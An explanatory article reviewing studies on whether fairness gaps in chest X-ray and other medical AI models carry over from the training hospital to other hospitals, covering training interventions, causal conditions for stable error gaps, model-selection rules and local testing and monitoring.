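Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR, then measured the gaps between patient groups on images from Boston and from elsewhere. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*.

The models, all DenseNet-121 networks, covered four findings ("No Finding", enlarged heart, pleural effusion and pneumothorax) and four ways of grouping patients (by age, sex, race, and sex and race together). For each of these 16 pairings, the researchers used six training procedures, 12 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and three random seeds.

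### One data-handling intervention among six procedures

The six procedures were:

- ordinary training
- resampling, here to groups of equal size
- GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss
- DANN, in which a second network tries to predict the patient's group from the disease model's features, and the disease model learns to prevent this
- CDANN, which does the same but takes the diagnosis into account
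- weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training.

Of the six procedures, only resampling changes how the data is handled. It was used for 576 of the models, but the paper reports little about them. In Boston, resampling reduced gaps "in certain contexts". A chart compares all six procedures on the external datasets, but the text gives no figure for resampling. The text does report that DANN had the smallest external gaps on average, so the average gap with resampling must have been larger.

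The study is therefore weak evidence about resampling itself, but much better evidence about whether a small gap at the training hospital predicts a small gap at other hospitals, which matters for every intervention.

Yang and colleagues measured gaps in underdiagnosis between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, between women and men, between Black and white patients, and between Black women and white men. In Boston, ordinary training left age gaps of up to 30 percentage points. For diagnoses of an enlarged heart, GroupDRO and DANN could close a 20-point age gap with little change in AUROC.

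### Accuracy carried over, but fairness often did not

The external images came from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM-ACR. SIIM-ACR has 11,582 images for detecting pneumothorax and comes from Bethesda, as does ChestX-ray14, so the five datasets represent only four places.

For each of the 16 combinations of finding and grouping, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' internal and external results. The correlation for AUROC was high in all 16, so the best models in Boston were usually also the best elsewhere, but they could still lose accuracy. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, reports that specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears) fell by up to 24% in external tests.

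The correlation for group gaps varied widely. It was 0.98 for pleural effusion between age groups, but −0.50 for pneumothorax between Black women and white men. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three. When the correlation is negative, a developer who picks the model with the smallest gap in Boston will tend to get a larger gap elsewhere. Even a correlation of 0.98 doesn't guarantee a small gap at a new hospital, because the correlation would be perfect even if every model's gap doubled there.

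The correlation of −0.50 has a p value of 0.0044, which implies about 30 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.7 and −0.2. The estimate comes only from Stanford, because no other external dataset records race. Yang and colleagues also analysed each external dataset separately, which gave 42 combinations of dataset, finding and grouping, only eight of which involve race.

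For the correlations, however, the researchers merged the external datasets. Lotfinia and colleagues showed that pooling data from different hospitals can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any one hospital. Some age comparisons also include very few patients. SIIM-ACR has only about 100 images of patients over 80, and if pneumothorax is as common among them as in the whole dataset, only about 30 of those images show it.

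The researchers chose decision thresholds that maximised the F1 score "separately for each dataset". If this includes the external datasets, each one got a threshold fitted to its own labels. The gaps still did not carry over, even with this advantage, which a hospital using a product with a fixed threshold would not have. But a threshold fitted this way also shifts with the disease rate, and that shift alone can widen or narrow a gap.

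Most of the images were taken before 2018, so it is unclear how well the correlations apply to newer models and scanners. Most of the labels come from reports, and some of the change in the gaps may come from those labels.

### Splitting an external gap into its parts

Yang and colleagues also propose a way to trace where an external gap comes from. For groups 1 and 2, let G be the error rate of group 1 minus that of group 2, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the change in each group's error rate from the training hospital to the new one. Then

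G_external = G_internal + Δ₁ − Δ₂.

An intervention at the training hospital can reduce the gap between groups there (G_internal) to zero, but there will still be a gap at another hospital if moving the model affects its performance more for one group than for the other.

One example is an ordinary model trained to predict "No Finding" on CheXpert, from Stanford, and tested on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. A false positive here means that the model wrongly cleared a sick patient. At Stanford, the false positive rate was almost the same for women and men. In Boston, it was 3.9 percentage points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

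The paper prints the internal gap as −0.1 points, which doesn't fit the other figures. If the gap is women's rate minus men's, −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 gives 3.0. The sum is correct if women's rate at Stanford was 0.1 points higher than men's:

0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2.

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, gave the same figures. The sign makes little practical difference, because the internal gap was not significant and nearly all of the external gap arose in the move to another hospital.

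The formula is true by definition, so it can show whose errors increased but not why. To find the cause, a hospital would also need to compare AUROC for each sex and know what differs between the two hospitals.

### Which differences between hospitals preserve a gap

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use a causal graph to work out when a gap between groups stays the same across hospitals. For a diagnostic image, the patient's demographics (A) influence both the diagnosis (Y) and the image (X), and the diagnosis influences the image. A fourth variable, the hospital (S), has an arrow to every variable that differs directly between hospitals.

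The gaps in false positive and false negative rates stay the same if

X ⊥ S | Y, A,

which means that the image does not depend on the hospital once the diagnosis and patient group are known. Sick patients from a given group then look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones. The model gives them the same range of scores, so a fixed threshold produces the same error rates.

| What differs between the hospitals | Example | Gap in error rates at a fixed threshold |
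|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients | More patients over 80 | Stays the same |
| Only disease rates within groups | More pneumonia among women | Stays the same |
| How the images look | A different scanner | Can change |
| Several of these at once | A new scanner used mainly for sicker patients | Can change |

The groups must be defined by every trait whose mix changes between hospitals. Suppose a model misses disease in 10% of sick patients under 60 and 30% of older ones, whatever their race. At the first hospital, half of the sick patients of each race are over 60, so the model misses disease in 20% of both Black and white patients who have it. At the second, 80% of sick white patients and 40% of sick Black patients are over 60. The miss rate is now 26% for white patients and 18% for Black patients, although the rate within each age group is the same as before.

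The table's second row also depends on both hospitals using the label in the same way. If one hospital labels mild cases as disease and the other doesn't, patients with the same label will look different at the two hospitals.

Other measures are less stable. If disease becomes more common in one group, the model will call a larger share of that group positive, so the gap in positive calls between groups changes even though the error rates stay the same. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that making a model fair at the first hospital guarantees fairness at the second mostly when the hospitals differ only in demographics.

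### Testing what has changed

To find out what differs between two hospitals, Schrouff and colleagues test each variable after adjusting for its causes. For the diagnosis, the steps are:

1. Train a simple model to predict, from demographics alone, which hospital a patient came from.
2. Use its predictions to weight the patients so that both hospitals have the same demographic mix.
3. Compare the weighted disease rates, and repeat with many random samples of patients.

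The weight for a patient with demographics a at hospital s is proportional to 1 / P(a | s). Suppose 20% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second are over 60, and disease affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients at both. The overall disease rates are 14% and 20%, and they differ only because the age mix does. Weighting makes younger and older patients count equally at each hospital, so both rates become 20%.

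Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers first summarise each image with the outputs of a diagnostic model. They then weight patients by diagnosis as well as demographics. When they compared random samples from the same dataset, the tests gave false positives about 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With a small sample, the tests can easily miss a real difference, so a negative result doesn't prove that a gap will stay the same.

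They applied the tests to a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. On US patients, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, but on 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points. Accuracy fell from 89% to 82% for adults under 30 and from 88% to 69% for patients over 65. The tests found differences between the US and Colombian data in the patients' ages, the rates of three conditions, and the images themselves.

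Their other example used patient records from one Boston hospital. A model trained in general intensive-care units predicted which patients would stay more than three days. Adjusting its predictions reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in those units. In the hospital's cardiac units, the same adjustment increased the gap from about 7 points to 11.4. The reason for admission, which the model did not receive, probably influenced the patients' age, treatment and length of stay. Neither example involves radiology, but the second shows that an adjustment that narrows a gap in one ward can widen it in another, even within the same hospital.

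Chest X-ray datasets also differ in several ways at once. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences in disease rates and image features between MIMIC-CXR and the external datasets, both overall and within most patient groups. But with so many images, even trivial differences are significant. They also didn't compare images of patients with the same diagnosis within each group, the comparison that matters for error rates. Their tests therefore can't show which differences changed the gaps.

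### Choosing models that encode less about the patient

A developer needs another way to choose a model if the smallest internal gap is an unreliable guide. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training hospital. They applied each rule to the models with an AUROC close to that of the best ordinary model, then compared the chosen model's external gap with the smallest available.

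Choosing the model whose features encoded the least demographic information gave smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest internal gap. This fits the internal results, where models that encoded more demographic information tended to have wider gaps. In Boston, for example, the correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.82 for "No Finding" between age groups and 0.59 for pneumothorax between the sexes.

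The size of the benefit is less clear. The paper reports a p value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for this comparison, but a rank test on two sets of 42 results can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. The researchers appear to have treated random resamples as independent, as in the CheXzero study. Trafton's 2024 MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes models trained to hide the patient's group as only "slightly" fairer at new hospitals than those trained to protect the worst-off group.

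### How removing demographic information can create bias

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, a September 2026 paper, argues that developers should not try to remove all demographic information. If a model's features have the same distribution in every group, it will label the same share of each group positive, which causes errors when disease rates differ between groups.

Suppose 10 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men have a disease, and the model has to call 25 of each positive. Even if it ranks every patient perfectly, it will wrongly flag 15 healthy women and miss 15 sick men. The false negative rate is then zero for women and 38% for men. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the groups' disease rates and e₀ and e₁ are the shares of patients the model gets wrong, then

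e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

A milder approach removes demographic information separately among sick and healthy patients. The model can then call more men positive if more men are sick, while the error rates stay equal. The error rates also stay equal at a new hospital with different disease rates, as long as patients with the same diagnosis still look the same. But the risk scores can't be calibrated for both groups when their disease rates differ. The method can also hide real differences in severity between the groups' sick patients.

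The researchers tested both approaches on CheXpert. They removed half of the images of women with the disease so that disease rates differed more between women and men.

| Finding | Information about sex | AUROC for disease | AUROC for predicting sex | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Kept | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema | Reduced overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
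| Edema | Reduced within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | Kept | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart | Reduced overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | Reduced within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk is from the true disease rate. For edema, this gap grew from 1 to 10 percentage points when the method reduced information about sex overall, and the gap in precision doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

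But the gap in error rates shrank, contrary to the theory. It grew, as the theory predicted, in four of five datasets of tables, such as census and credit records. In the Dutch census data, it rose from 0.05 to 0.31. On the X-rays, the methods had not removed all the information, since a network could still predict sex better than chance. The researchers suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods also left some of the information in place. Removing some of it may keep a model from relying on it too much, while removing all of it would cause errors.

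This could reconcile the paper with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose best procedure, DANN, tries to hide the patient's group without regard to diagnosis. They also found the same drawback in Boston, where models with smaller gaps in error rates for "No Finding" had larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The 2026 paper includes no tests at another hospital, so it doesn't show whether the smaller error gaps or the calibration problems would carry over.

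### Encoding is a poor guide to what a model uses

Kim and colleagues, whose attempt to remove race left the race gap almost unchanged, also give a reason to doubt selecting models by how strongly they encode a characteristic. They repeated the removal for 24 patient characteristics, including 20 medical conditions. Sex was the easiest to predict from the models' features, with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the AUROC for disease by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.77), yet removing it lowered the disease AUROC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic.

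The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops, and how easily the characteristic could be predicted explained very little more. Removing heart failure and another heart condition also widened the race gap in AUROC from 0.071 to 0.079, because it reduced the classifiers' performance more for some groups than for others.

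Kim and colleagues' results don't directly contradict those of Yang and colleagues. They measured AUROC gaps with fixed features, whereas Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks and measured error rates, which can differ between groups even when AUROC doesn't. But if models can encode a trait without using it, weak encoding is at best a reason to prefer one of two otherwise similar models, and can't replace measuring errors at the hospital that will use the model.

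### Testing, training and monitoring at the hospital

In Trafton's article, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead researchers, recommends that hospitals test outside models on their own data and train models on their own data when they have enough. Yang and colleagues point out that, as of 2024, the FDA did not require external testing and relied on the developer's own assessment.

A useful local test needs many patients. If the false positive rate for "No Finding" is about 20%, a hospital would need roughly 1,200 sick women and 1,200 sick men to estimate a 3.2-point gap with a margin of error no larger than the gap. Few hospitals could do this for every finding and group, so hospitals may need to start with the most common diseases and look for large gaps. Kim and colleagues suggest first checking the characteristics most strongly associated with a finding among the hospital's own patients.

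Training a model locally avoids the changes that come from moving it to a new hospital, but it doesn't remove the gaps between patient groups. The models trained and tested in Boston had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups with ordinary training. A hospital that trains its own model still has to measure these gaps and may need an intervention. If it has few images, its model may also be less accurate than one from elsewhere.

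Schrouff and colleagues advise developers to collect data early from the hospitals where they expect to use a model. A hospital can then run the model without showing its results to doctors, and retrain it if the errors differ too much between groups. This trial run would also show, before the model affects any patient, whether a fix that worked at the training hospital still works.

A successful test can go out of date when the hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend continuously monitoring patients' outcomes and the model's accuracy, both overall and for each group. Hospitals can also use the formula for splitting an external gap to track changes over time, with last year's results in place of the training hospital's. If the gap between women and men grows from 1 point to 4, the formula shows whether the model has become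 worse for women or better for men, which call for different responses.
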